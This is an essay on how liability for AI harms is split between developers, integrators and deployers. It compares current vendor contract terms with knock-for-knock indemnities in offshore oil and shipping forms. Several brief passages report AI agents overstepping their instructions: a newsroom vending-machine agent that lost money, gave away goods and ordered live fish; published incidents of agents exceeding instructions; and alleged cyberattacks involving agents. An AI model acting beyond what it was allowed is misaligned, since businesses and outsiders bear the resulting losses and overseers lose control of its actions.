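# What Standard Form Contracts in Hazardous Industries Suggest for Allocating Liability Between AI Developers and Deployers

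## Developers, deployers and how the law divides losses without a contract

A standard form is a published contract template that firms adopt whole or with amendments. Oil companies, shipowners and engineering contractors have used such forms for decades, and many of the forms specify in advance which firm will pay for an accident, often regardless of fault. Firms that build and use artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar problem, because several firms are usually involved in any one AI system, and its failure can injure people or cause large financial losses. If the firms have not agreed who pays, the general law decides, and in places that law is still uncertain.

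### The supply chain of an AI system

A hospital might use software to look for tumours in scans. The developer trains the AI model behind that software and supplies it to others. A cloud host runs the model on its computers. An integrator, here a medical software company, adapts the model or builds a product on it and sells the result. The hospital is the deployer because it uses the product in its own business. The patient had no part in making or choosing the system. Lawyers call someone in the patient's position a third party, but "outsider" is a plainer word for a person harmed who has not signed the contract and is not on the staff or an affiliate of anyone who has.

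Real supply chains are more complicated. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that several integrators may work one after another or side by side. A developer that sells its own chatbot is also an integrator.

Developers, integrators and deployers each know different things about an AI system. Reed and colleagues argue that developers know their models' limitations and recorded failures but not how customers will use them. Integrators adapt the model to the setting where the harm happens, but they are often smaller and technically weaker. Deployers understand their own use best but may never hear of a flaw found further up the chain, partly because of commercial secrecy. Some risks also arise only when one firm's technology is combined with another's, so nobody could have reported them earlier. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes much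 the same split in knowledge among the roles in the European Union's AI Act. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses Cobbe and colleagues' term "accountability horizon" for the problem that a firm sees little of the chain beyond the companies it has contracts with.

How much control a developer keeps over a model depends largely on how it releases the model. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan compares the main release methods in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under closed release, customers reach the model only through a website or software connection that the developer runs, so the developer can watch for suspicious use, correct the model and cut a customer off. Under open release, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download them and remove the safeguards through further training, and the developer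 cannot monitor or correct the copies. A contractual promise to watch for misuse therefore has practical value under closed release but very little under open release.

### What the injured person can claim

Suppose the software misses a tumour and the patient sues. The patient has no contract with the integrator or the developer, so the claim against them falls under tort law, which covers wrongs between people who have made no agreement. Under negligence, the most general tort rule, the patient must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell below the required standard, and that this failure caused a foreseeable loss.

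Very few such cases about AI have reached English courts. The best guide is a legal statement that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of lawyers, published on 7 July 2026 (Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). The statement does not bind judges, but courts have often cited the group's earlier statements, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* by Whittaker, who sat on the expert group that supported the work.

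According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the statement exposes firms to more liability the closer they are to the patient. The hospital has a duty it cannot delegate, so it could be liable for a fault in the tool even after taking every reasonable precaution. The integrator may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. The developer of the general-purpose model probably owes no duty for uses it could not foresee. The taskforce accepts that a developer might owe a duty if it releases a model it knows to be dangerous without suitable safeguards, but expects such cases to be rare. It compares the developer to a knife maker who knows that some buyers are violent. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of an AI model could do far wider damage than misuse of a knife.

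Foreseeability limits claims in the United States as well. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, note that the law does not hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people plan by phone, and that the same reasoning could apply to general-purpose models. Ramakrishnan adds that American negligence law protects people against purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a consumer, existing doctrine may leave the consumer with no negligence claim against anybody. He wants courts to widen the duty of care. Until they do, a firm that fears financial loss from someone else's model has good reason to seek protection by contract.

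Product liability instead requires a defective product, and in its strict form the claimant need not prove that the maker was careless. Whether it applies to AI depends on whether software counts as a product. In Britain, Whittaker reports, pure software probably does not, although the Law Commission plans to review the point. American law is unsettled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal trial court in 2025 treated a chatbot as a product because the complaint attacked specific design features. The companies later agreed to settle. The question is now open in California, where a court coordinated twelve cases over ChatGPT in February 2026. According to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as a "software-based service".

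The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and it makes several firms liable at once: the manufacturer of the finished product, the manufacturer of a defective component, and anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. On a natural reading, the medical software company is the manufacturer and the model developer is the maker of a component. The developer has a defence if the fault lay in the design of the finished product or in the integrator's instructions. The directive protects only individuals, and it covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, except property used exclusively for professional purposes. It therefore does not cover a deployer's own business losses.

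American law makes a component supplier liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier plays a substantial part in building it into the product. Wang and colleagues expect component rules like this to work badly for AI. The rules depend on courts being able to tell the component from the product afterwards. When an integrator trains a model further, it changes the model itself, so judges would have to reconstruct each modification and connect it to the harm, which would be expensive.

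### Who pays the victim and who bears the cost

A loss of this kind raises two questions that people often treat as one: who must pay the person harmed, and which firm bears the cost after the firms settle accounts among themselves.

The law tends to treat the victim generously. Where several firms are liable for the same damage, the usual rule is joint and several liability, which lets the claimant collect the full sum from any one of them. The EU directive adopts this rule. If a court holds the hospital and the integrator liable for £5 million, the patient can collect all of it from the hospital, which must then try to recover the integrator's share.

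In England and Wales the hospital would rely on the UK Parliament's *Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978*, which entitles anyone liable for damage to recover a contribution from anyone else liable for the same damage. The court awards what is "just and equitable" given each party's responsibility, from nothing to a complete indemnity. One example is a building-site dispute that came before the High Court in 2025, in a judgment on The National Archives website. A worker fell through a hole between two floors. The subcontractor that had engaged him settled his claim, then sought a contribution from the main contractor's insurers. The first judge put 20% of the blame on the worker and split the rest equally between the two firms. On a loss of £100,000, the worker would bear £20,000 and each firm £40,000.

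The hospital or the integrator can claim a contribution only from a firm that was itself liable to the victim, and for AI this may be the most important feature of the default rules. CMS's *Obtaining a contribution towards another's losses* gives the example of a contractor whom an owner sues over a defective wall. The subcontractor that built the wall owes the owner nothing, so the contractor has to sue for breach of the subcontract. If the taskforce is right that an AI developer seldom owes the patient a duty, the hospital and the integrator usually can't claim a contribution from it either, and they bear the loss unless a contract passes it up the supply chain. Under the EU directive, the maker of a defective component is liable to the victim directly, so a firm that has paid can pursue the developer under national law. A developer could therefore owe quite different amounts for the same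 model in London and in Paris.

The 1978 Act also preserves any contractual right to an indemnity and any express term that regulates or excludes contribution, provided the term would otherwise be enforceable. Firms can therefore replace the judge's division with their own, but they cannot bargain away the patient's claim, because the patient agreed to nothing. Under the EU directive, no contract term can limit or exclude the liability it creates towards the injured person. A contract between firms can therefore settle only which of them bears the cost in the end, and an indemnity protects a firm only as far as the firm that gave it can pay. If the integrator promised to cover the hospital and then goes bankrupt, the hospital still owes the patient £5 million.

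### The clauses and the insurance behind them

The basic tool is the indemnity, a promise to cover another party's loss or liability of a stated kind. The integrator might promise to repay the hospital for whatever the hospital has to pay patients because of faults in the software. Software vendors have long given such promises against infringement claims. WSGR's *Will Indemnification Commitments Address Market Demands in AI?* (2024) explains that they do so because the vendor is the party most likely to be responsible for the claim and the best placed to defend it. But an indemnity need not follow responsibility. Under the knock-for-knock indemnities used in offshore work, each side bears the losses from harm to its own people and property, whoever was at fault.

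Other clauses limit liability. An exclusion removes liability for a kind of loss, such as income the hospital loses while the software is out of service. A liability cap sets the most that one party can owe the other. If the integrator's indemnity is capped at £2 million, the hospital recovers £2 million of its £5 million and bears the remaining £3 million. A carve-out exempts some losses or conduct from an indemnity or a cap. If the cap does not apply to personal injury, the integrator again bears the full £5 million.

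The integrator will then try to recover its loss under its own contract with the developer. If that contract caps the developer's liability at £100,000, the integrator bears the remaining £4.9 million. A&O Shearman calls firms in this position the "squeezed middle". The usual remedy is a flow-down, which repeats the terms of one contract in the next along the chain, but the integrator needs enough bargaining power to get it.

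First-party insurance covers the buyer's own losses, such as the hospital's cost of restoring records that the software has corrupted. Liability insurance covers claims that others bring against the buyer, such as the patient's. Once an insurer has paid, subrogation lets it pursue whoever else was liable, so the hospital's insurer can claim against the integrator. Insurers do not always use this right, and Keoghs' *Share and share alike* warns them against settling a claim in full without noticing that another party could contribute to it or take it over entirely. An insurer normally gets no better rights than its customer had, so a hospital that has given up its claims against the integrator has given up its insurer's as well, which is why insurers want to know what their customers have signed.

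### Why firms use a standard form

Standard forms are cheaper than writing every clause above afresh for each deal, because the parties start from a text both already know and argue only about the amendments. A well-used form also builds up a body of court decisions, so a firm signing it can find out how judges have read a disputed phrase. An insurer that has studied the form once can price cover for many customers without analysing each contract in full.

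In a May 2026 article on Wired-Gov, the trade body techUK found no clear framework for dividing responsibility along AI supply chains, and described organisations falling back on tort and contract law to manage risks that neither was designed for. A standard form contract could give them a firmer basis for dividing losses, but it might also make them less careful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains why, using Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law. Where several parties could each reduce a harm, a rule that exposes one of them to no loss encourages that party to spend too little on prevention. A contract that moves every loss away from the developer is such a rule. The concern is greatest with a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, because a single flaw in it can reach every product built on it.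 Can clauses like those in industrial contracts divide the losses from such a model, and how much less care would the firms take if they did?

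## What AI contracts say now, and which statutes override them

AI developers already sell on something close to a standard form. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft each publish commercial terms, which most business customers accept without changes, often by ticking a box. The seller's own lawyers write these terms, whereas many forms in shipping, construction and offshore work come from trade bodies that consult both buyers and sellers. The AI terms leave the customer with most of the loss when a model gives a wrong answer or when an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) does something harmful.

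### What four developers offer and demand

OpenAI's business customers sign a general agreement, and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) add rules for particular products. The current general agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms. ConductAtlas's summary of the liability cap and intellectual property indemnity matches the text that OpenAI published in May 2025, so the older text is probably still a good guide to the details. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are undated but took effect on 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas. Google combines general cloud terms with terms for each service and keeps a public log of changes to both. Microsoft has a general Customer Agreement and separate product terms.

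| Developer and version | Most it will pay | What it covers for the customer | What the customer covers for it | Position on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: general agreement of May 2025 (replaced January 2026), service terms of 13 November 2026 | Fees paid in the 12 months before the event; no cap on indemnities, gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Intellectual property claims over the service and its outputs | Claims over misuse, the customer's applications and its content | "As is"; the customer judges accuracy |
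| Anthropic: commercial terms effective 17 June 2025 | Fees paid in the previous 12 months; no cap on indemnities | Intellectual property claims over paid use and outputs | Claims over the customer's inputs and breaches of the usage rules | "As is"; no promise of accuracy |
| Google Cloud: general terms changed 1 June 2026, service terms changed 29 July 2026 | Fees over 12 months; no cap on indemnities | Intellectual property claims over training data, and over outputs of listed paid services | Claims over the customer's materials and breaches of the use restrictions | Outputs may be inaccurate |
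| Microsoft: Customer Agreement, 2025 wording | Fees paid for the product in the 12 months before the incident; no cap on the duty to defend | Copyright claims over outputs, if the customer kept the required safeguards on | Infringement claims over the customer's data; claims that its use broke the law or harmed someone | The user answers for GitHub Copilot's suggestions |

All four caps are based on what the customer paid the developer over the past year, not on how much harm the model could cause. If the software company in the tumour example paid £100,000 for the model in that time, it can recover at most £100,000, however much it owes the patient. A customer that spends little but uses the model for something dangerous therefore gets the least protection relative to its risk.

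The company may not recover even the capped amount, because it must first show that the developer broke a promise, and the developers promise little. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement warrants only that the service will match its documentation in all material respects. Anthropic disclaims any warranty of accuracy and requires customers to tell their own users to check factual statements independently. Anthropic's limits also apply to claims in negligence and strict product liability, so a customer cannot avoid them by suing in tort. OpenAI lifts its cap for gross negligence, meaning carelessness much worse than the ordinary kind, but Anthropic does not.

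Neither side's indemnity has a cap. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the customer must cover third-party claims related to its applications or its content, including the model's output. If the patient sued OpenAI over the hospital's tool, the software company would have to defend OpenAI and pay the damages without limit. It might owe OpenAI millions but could recover at most £100,000 from it. The clause does not specify whether it applies when OpenAI's own carelessness caused the harm, and similar omissions have led to much litigation in older industries. Microsoft's clause is about as broad, covering any claim that the customer's use of a product harmed a third party.

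Anthropic asks less of its customers. They cover claims related to their inputs or to use that breaks Anthropic's rules, except to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of law or breach of the agreement. But "related to" is loose wording. Every output responds to an input, so a determined lawyer could argue that almost any claim over an output is also related to the input.

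A customer's line of business can make its position worse. OpenAI says its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and it forbids using ChatGPT for Healthcare to analyse medical images. A company that built the tumour tool on that product would breach the terms, and that breach is itself a ground for the indemnity it owes OpenAI.

The newest terms address agents directly and put the risk on the customer. OpenAI makes customers responsible for what its agents do and share on their behalf, for supervising the agents in proportion to the possible consequences, and for any purchases the agents make. ConductAtlas recorded that Google extended its use restrictions in October 2026 to cover AI agents as well as its services, so a customer can now break the restrictions by giving an agent a forbidden task.

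*Regulating AI Agents* describes a vending machine that the *Wall Street Journal* let an Anthropic model run at its headquarters. The agent lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. Under terms like OpenAI's, a business running such an agent would bear those losses unless it could prove the developer had broken a warranty.

### Why developers cover copyright claims and little else

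Copyright is the main exception. All four developers promise to defend paying customers if a rights holder sues over a model's output. Google Cloud announced two such promises in October 2023, one for claims over its training data and one for claims over its models' output. Anthropic followed soon afterwards. By then such cover had become standard for paying customers, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*, even though the lawsuits over training data were unsettled.

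Developers introduced copyright indemnities partly because businesses were then wary of a product that might get them sued, and several developers were already defendants in the same dispute. Whether a developer may lawfully train on copyrighted work is also much the same question for every customer, so the developer can argue it once for all of them. Only the developer knows what data it used. Software vendors' older infringement indemnities rest on much the same reasoning. The developer can also reduce the risk with filters that block close copies, and can require customers to leave them on.

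A wrong answer is different because the harm depends on what the customer does with it. The same mistake may be harmless in a draft email and fatal in a drug chart. The developer usually cannot see how the answer will be used or price the risk, and has some reason to fear that customers with cover for mistakes would check for them less. A single flaw could also reach every customer at once and make the total loss too large for the developer to promise to cover. But that cannot fully explain the difference, because a ruling against a developer's training data would also affect every customer at once, and developers took on that risk.

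Control over the use is the better explanation, but it weakens as agents do more of the work. A customer that lets an agent run for hours has few chances to check each step, and the developer's training largely determines how the agent behaves. The developer may then be better placed than the customer to prevent the harm, which was the argument for covering copyright.

OpenAI withdraws its copyright promise if the customer knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe, or if the customer disabled, ignored or did not use the filters and safety features OpenAI provides. The promise also excludes trademark claims over output used in trade, content from other companies' offerings, and all services still in beta. Anthropic sets similar limits and also excludes claims that a customer has practised a patented invention contained in an output.

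Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* reproduces Google's conditions, probably from an earlier version. Under that wording, Google does not cover a customer that keeps using an output after the rights holder complains, or one that used free credits instead of paying. Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity* quotes another older clause, which excludes preview products from the indemnity.

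Coverage can also depend on which model a customer chooses. Google Cloud's list of covered services names five families of Google's own models for customers who build on its AI platform. The same platform offers more than 200 models from Google and its partners, according to Google Cloud's website, and Google's promise over outputs may not cover the partners' models.

### How common such terms are

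Two studies from 2026 compared terms across more companies. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, examined 14 documents from nine providers of AI coding tools, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and GitHub, as they stood on 12 February 2026. Two researchers read the documents independently and discussed ambiguous clauses until they agreed. Across the nine providers, users received rights in the output and responsibility for whether it was correct and lawful. The indemnities that providers required varied more. Replit, which hosts a coding platform, requires users to cover any loss it suffers from their use of the platform. Cursor, a code editor, requires an indemnity only for unauthorised use, legal violations and the content users submit.

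Treude quotes an Anthropic clause capping liability at $100 or what the user paid, whichever is greater. That cap is in Anthropic's consumer terms, so it does not apply to businesses that buy access under the commercial terms. Treude also highlights OpenAI's rule that customers lose the output indemnity if they disable safety features. That rule was still in force in November 2026. The sample is small and uneven, since Amazon's only entry is a 2023 service level agreement, so the results are better evidence of the usual pattern than of how often each clause occurs.

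Treude observes that the terms treat whatever an agent does as the user's own act, however much the agent decided for itself. Treude considers this coherent while a person supervises closely, but less clearly adequate when the agent starts and completes changes alone.

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the terms of six consumer chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and DeepSeek. Two annotators answered 59 questions about each service's terms, using 21 documents as they stood on 6 November 2025, and a colleague with experience of legal texts settled their disagreements. No provider gave any assurance of performance, stability or accuracy. All six disclaimed warranties and reserved the right to change the service without notice, and the terms were no better for paying customers. The French and Chinese providers were as unwilling as the American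 ones to vouch for their outputs. The study left out business contracts, and European consumer law may invalidate terms that would bind a company.

Advice to buyers often says that 88% of AI vendors cap their own liability. The figure comes from TermScout, a contract analysis company, whose data appeared in March 2025 through CodeX, Stanford University's centre for legal informatics. People who repeat the figure generally do not say how many contracts TermScout counted or how it chose them, so it is weak evidence about the whole market. It also records only whether a cap exists, so a vendor that limits its liability to one month's fees counts the same as one that accepts liability up to ten times the annual fee.

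In the same data, only 33% of the vendors offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims, and only 17% of the contracts included a warranty that the product would match its documentation. If these figures are roughly right, the copyright promises of the four large developers are unusual in the wider market, and a deployer that buys from a smaller vendor often has no such cover.

### The integrator's gap

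Caps this low leave the integrator in what A&O Shearman calls the "squeezed middle", because a deployer with bargaining power can demand far more cover than the integrator can get from the developer. Insurance may not make up the difference, since some insurers have begun to exclude AI losses.

The gap exists even for copyright, where the developers' promises look strongest. OpenAI withdraws its output indemnity where the output was "modified, transformed, or used in combination" with products it did not provide. The clause does not require the combination to have caused the infringement, so on a literal reading an integrator could lose the indemnity through its ordinary work of combining a model's output with its own products. Anthropic's exclusion is narrower because it applies only to the extent that the claim arises from the combination, and this difference may matter more to an integrator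 than the headline promise.

Some integrators pass the gap in protection on to the deployer. The software vendor IPsoft excludes claims over infringing output from its customer indemnity, does not guarantee that outputs are accurate, and requires customers to follow the terms of the AI companies it relies on. The deployer must therefore follow the developer's restrictions but does not receive the protection the developer gives the integrator.

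The terms of the two contracts can also stop matching over time. Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice, while an integrator's contract with a hospital may run for years. Anthropic can also suspend a customer's access if it reasonably believes that one of the customer's users is breaking its rules, and it accepts no liability for the resulting losses. If the integrator has promised the hospital uninterrupted service, the integrator must pay for the outage. OpenAI's 2025 agreement protects customers more on one point, because OpenAI promised not to materially reduce the output indemnity without the customer's written consent.

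The software company also risks inconsistent rulings. The hospital would probably sue it in an English court, but the company's claim against Anthropic would go to an arbitrator, a private judge whom the parties appoint, sitting in Dublin. The arbitrator does not have to agree with the court. The court could hold the company liable because the model was faulty, and the arbitrator could then reject the company's claim after finding that the model was not faulty.

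### Rules that apply whatever the contract says

The strictest limits protect people who are not party to the contract. The EU's product liability directive overrides contract terms that would reduce an injured person's claim, and it also weakens disclaimers about use. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) note in *Law at the Speed of AI* that courts must judge whether a product is defective by its reasonably foreseeable use, and must take account of its ability to keep learning after release. A statement that a model is not meant for diagnosis will therefore not settle whether it is defective if the developer could foresee that doctors would use it for diagnosis. The statement might even help the patient, as evidence that the developer had considered that use.

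The directive leaves far more room for contracts between firms. For example, a manufacturer may waive its right to recover from a very small company that supplied its software. Frontier developers are too large to qualify, so whether an integrator can give them the same waiver depends on national law. An indemnity like OpenAI's would go further than a waiver, because the patient could collect from the developer and the developer could then collect from the integrator.

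The EU's AI Act assigns duties to firms but gives victims no claim for compensation. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Article 25 of the Act determines which firm counts as the "provider" of a high-risk system and so has the heaviest duties. A firm becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk. A software company that turns a general-purpose AI system into a tumour detector would fall under the last rule. Only the rule about names allows firms to allocate the duties differently by contract.

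Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the firms that supply its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs. Statutes rarely require a clause between a developer and an integrator, and this one does not cover money. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements. When an integrator takes over as provider, the original provider must cooperate with it, unless the original provider has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Developers therefore have a reason to rule out those uses, and integrators who go ahead anyway may get less help with the most dangerous applications.

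None of this will have much effect soon. *Regulating AI Agents* reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, and that many agents may not count as high-risk.

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred firms that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that others were at fault. The rule applies equally to developers, integrators and deployers, and does not affect how they divide the loss among themselves.

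Blycha and colleagues reach a similar result from ordinary negligence law, relying largely on Australian and English cases. Foreseeability concerns the kind of harm, not the exact way it happens, so a deployer cannot escape liability just because nobody could have predicted what its agent would do. They argue that published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have already put deployers on notice. They have some interest in making the problem look large because they are promoting a legal registry for AI agents, but the foreseeability principle is old.

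California law, which governs Anthropic's contracts with customers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, also restricts liability caps. Section 1668 of the state's Civil Code voids contracts that exempt a party from responsibility for its own fraud, wilful injury or violation of law. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that the section also voids clauses that only limit damages for wilful injury. Courts usually enforce caps between businesses for ordinary negligence, which is the more likely fault when a model gives a bad answer. Irish law governs Anthropic's contracts with customers in Britain, so English rules on unfair contract terms may not help them.

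Two proposals in the US Congress would go further. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. As introduced, it would also bar developers from using contract terms with deployers that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability for harm. Of all these measures, it is aimed most directly at the clauses developers now use. Its effect would depend heavily on what counts as unreasonable. For example, a limit of twelve months' fees might be reasonable for a lost day's work but not for a death.

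The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). That liability alone would not stop a developer from recovering the damages from its customer under an indemnity, so Congress would also have to restrict indemnities to change who ultimately pays. Bills already introduced will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless they become law first.

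### What the courts have decided

The best-known cases so far concern whether a firm must pay the person harmed. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about a fare. The tribunal did not consider whether the airline could recover money from whoever supplied the chatbot. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California allowed a job applicant's claim to proceed against a company that sells AI screening software, on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent. On that theory, the vendor can be liable directly to an applicant it has no contract with.

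California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and cites alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents, including an incident at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The case could clarify what precautions a developer must take. OpenAI cannot use its customer contracts as a defence, because the state is not a party to them.

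None of these cases, nor the earlier suits over ChatGPT and Character.AI, has determined how a developer and a deployer should split the cost, and there appears to be no published ruling on the point. One reason is that Anthropic and OpenAI (in its 2025 agreement) both require binding arbitration, and arbitrators usually decide in private and set no precedent. Thousands of firms could use the same clause for years without learning how a judge would read it. An integrator that wants to know whether "used in combination" covers its ordinary business has no decision to consult, so it must either negotiate clearer wording or put a price on the risk itself.

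## How knock-for-knock indemnities work and where they came from

OpenAI's 2025 agreement leaves unclear whether a customer must indemnify the developer for the developer's own negligence. Offshore oil contracts usually settle this with a knock-for-knock clause, which expressly applies even when the protected party was negligent.

The clause suits crowded and dangerous workplaces. On an oil platform, the oil company that runs the field (the operator) hires separate firms to drill, dive, lift, cater and carry supplies. A trade body official told the industry news site Energy Voice in 2011 that ten or more companies often worked alongside each other offshore. Many of these firms have no contract with one another (Gordon, *An introduction to risk allocation in oil and gas contracts*).

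Two sets of standard forms show how the clause works. BIMCO, an international shipping association, publishes SUPPLYTIME, a contract for hiring an offshore support vessel and its crew for a period of time. The latest edition dates from 2017. The parties are the shipowner and the charterer, the firm that hires the vessel. LOGIC, a not-for-profit company owned by the UK offshore industry's trade body, publishes a series of forms for work that operators buy from contractors.

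### The two groups

A knock-for-knock clause must define who is on each side. In SUPPLYTIME 2017, the charterer's group includes the charterer, its clients, its co-venturers (the firms that share the investment in the project), the affiliates of all of these, contractors and subcontractors of every tier, and everyone's employees. The owner's group is defined the same way, but without clients and co-venturers. "Employees" also covers agents and invitees, so a journalist whom the charterer brings on board counts as one of the charterer's people. These memberships apply only to the project on which the vessel is working.

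The definitions decide who bears a loss, so small differences in wording can shift millions of dollars in liability. If the support vessel's crane drops a container on a cook who works for the platform's catering firm, the charterer bears the loss because the caterer is one of its contractors, even though the caterer has never dealt with the shipowner. Reed Smith's *Clause 14 of the 2017 form* (2017) describes the new definitions as an improvement but says the charterer's group should be clarified because the word "and" joins the items on the list.

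LOGIC's *General Conditions of Contract for Services On- and Off-shore* (2019) defines the operator's group more narrowly. The group includes the operator, its co-venturers, their affiliates and all their staff, but not the operator's other contractors. Under that form, the cook would be a third party to a contract between the operator and a crane company.

Most members of a group never sign the contract, so they need a way to rely on it. SUPPLYTIME uses a Himalaya clause, named after the ship in a 1955 English case. The owner and the charterer each contract partly as agent or trustee for the rest of their group, so a crew member who is sued personally can use the same defences as the shipowner. In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 made this easier by letting people outside a contract enforce terms that benefit them.

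### The promises about people and property

Under clause 14(a) of SUPPLYTIME 2017, the shipowner accepts that the charterer is not responsible for damage to the owner's vessel and other property, or for injury to anyone in the owner's group. The owner agrees to indemnify the charterer's group against claims arising from those losses. The charterer makes matching promises about its own group, and also takes on the risk of cargo and of anything the vessel tows.

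The indemnity matters because an injured worker has not signed away the right to sue. If the charterer's carelessness injures one of the shipowner's deckhands, the deckhand can still claim damages from the charterer, which then recovers the money from the shipowner. If the clause only barred the shipowner from suing, the charterer would have to bear that cost itself.

The promises apply even if the loss is caused "wholly or partially by the act, neglect, breach of duty" or default of the other group. *The development of knock-for-knock clauses in the last 15 years* (Noussia and Bolourian, 2023) describes this wording as stronger than that of earlier editions. LOGIC's indemnities apply "irrespective of cause" and even if the party that benefits was negligent. English law presumes that firms do not mean to give up their ordinary legal rights, so a drafter who wants an indemnity to cover negligence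 has to say so explicitly. Bracewell's *What are knock-for-knock indemnities?* (2022) advises naming negligence in every part of the clause that should cover it, because a court may treat an omission as deliberate.

A few added words can therefore undo the arrangement. In September 2021 the UK Ministry of Defence hired two vessels and a barge for work around the Falkland Islands under an amended *SUPPLYTIME 2017* (2021). The ministry inserted "subject always to the exclusion of negligence" into both sides' indemnities but left in the words about "neglect" that follow, so the sentence now seems both to include negligence and to exclude it. If the insertion prevails, a careless party loses its protection, and the parties must again argue about fault. That could hurt the ministry as easily as the shipowner, since the ministry's own staff might damage a vessel.

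*The false economy of amending knock for knock clauses*, from the Shipowners' Club, a mutual insurer for shipowners, reports subtler versions of the same change. Some charterers have replaced "even if" with "unless", which reverses the clause. Other amendments leave the shipowner liable for the first $100,000 of damage, or for everything above $1 million.

According to Conventus Law (2017), only three exceptions to SUPPLYTIME's knock-for-knock indemnities remain on the owner's side: the charterer pays to replace certain equipment that belongs to the owner, the salvage clause has its own rules, and both parties keep any right under maritime law to limit their total liability. The owner, in turn, must pay to remove the vessel if it becomes a wreck and the authorities order its removal.

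### A worked example

Suppose a contractor with a $10 million job on a platform causes a fire and is wholly at fault. The fire does $200 million of damage to the platform, $2 million of harm to the operator's staff, and $8 million of harm to the contractor's own people and equipment. The contract has no liability cap.

| Loss | Amount | Who bears it under a fault rule | Who bears it under knock-for-knock |
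|---|---|---|---|
| Platform damage | $200 million | Contractor | Operator |
| Injuries to the operator's staff | $2 million | Contractor | Operator |
| The contractor's own people and equipment | $8 million | Contractor | Contractor |
| Contractor's total | | $210 million | $8 million |
| Operator's total | | Nothing | $202 million |

The contractor loses 21 times the price of the job under the fault rule, but less than the price under knock-for-knock. The total loss is $210 million under both rules, and the knock-for-knock column would be the same if the operator had caused the fire or if both parties had been careless.

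The two promises are worded alike but differ greatly in value. The contractor gives up the chance to recover $8 million if the operator is at fault, and in return avoids a possible $202 million bill. A late 2021 Energy Voice article explains why operators agree to this. Otherwise, small contractors could not accept the risk of destroying a platform and would leave the industry, reducing competition. Larger ones would insure against it and add the premiums to their prices, so the operator would pay several times over to insure one platform. The operator knows what the platform is worth, can insure it once, and earns the most from the field.

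The saving is lost if the operator's insurer can reclaim the $200 million from the contractor, so knock-for-knock contracts usually require insurers to waive subrogation against the other group (Saraceni and Summers, 2016, *Reviewing Knock for Knock Indemnities*).

A liability cap of $10 million would also spare the contractor most of the platform loss, but the two firms would still have to argue about fault before the operator could collect the $10 million. The operator's injured staff, whom the cap does not bind, could sue the contractor, and the operator would not have promised to repay it. Knock-for-knock removes both problems, but the operator recovers nothing from the contractor that burned its platform.

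The LOGIC forms divide the cost of harm to outsiders by fault. If the fire injures the crew of a passing fishing boat, the crew can sue whoever was at fault, and the contractor and the operator each indemnify the other's group to the extent that their own group was negligent. Parchomovsky and Stavang, in *Contracting around tort defaults*, call this a "dual liability regime", because ordinary tort law still governs the industry's dealings with outsiders. An accident that harms both the platform and an outsider may still require an expensive inquiry into its causes.

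### Pollution, blowouts and lost production

Pollution usually harms outsiders, but the forms divide its cost by where it came from. In SUPPLYTIME 2017 the shipowner covers spills and leaks from the vessel, except leaks of its cargo. The charterer covers all other pollution. Each promise applies even if the other side was negligent. If a support vessel strikes a platform through bad steering, the shipowner pays for pollution from fuel that escapes from the vessel's tanks, and the charterer pays for pollution from oil that escapes from the platform.

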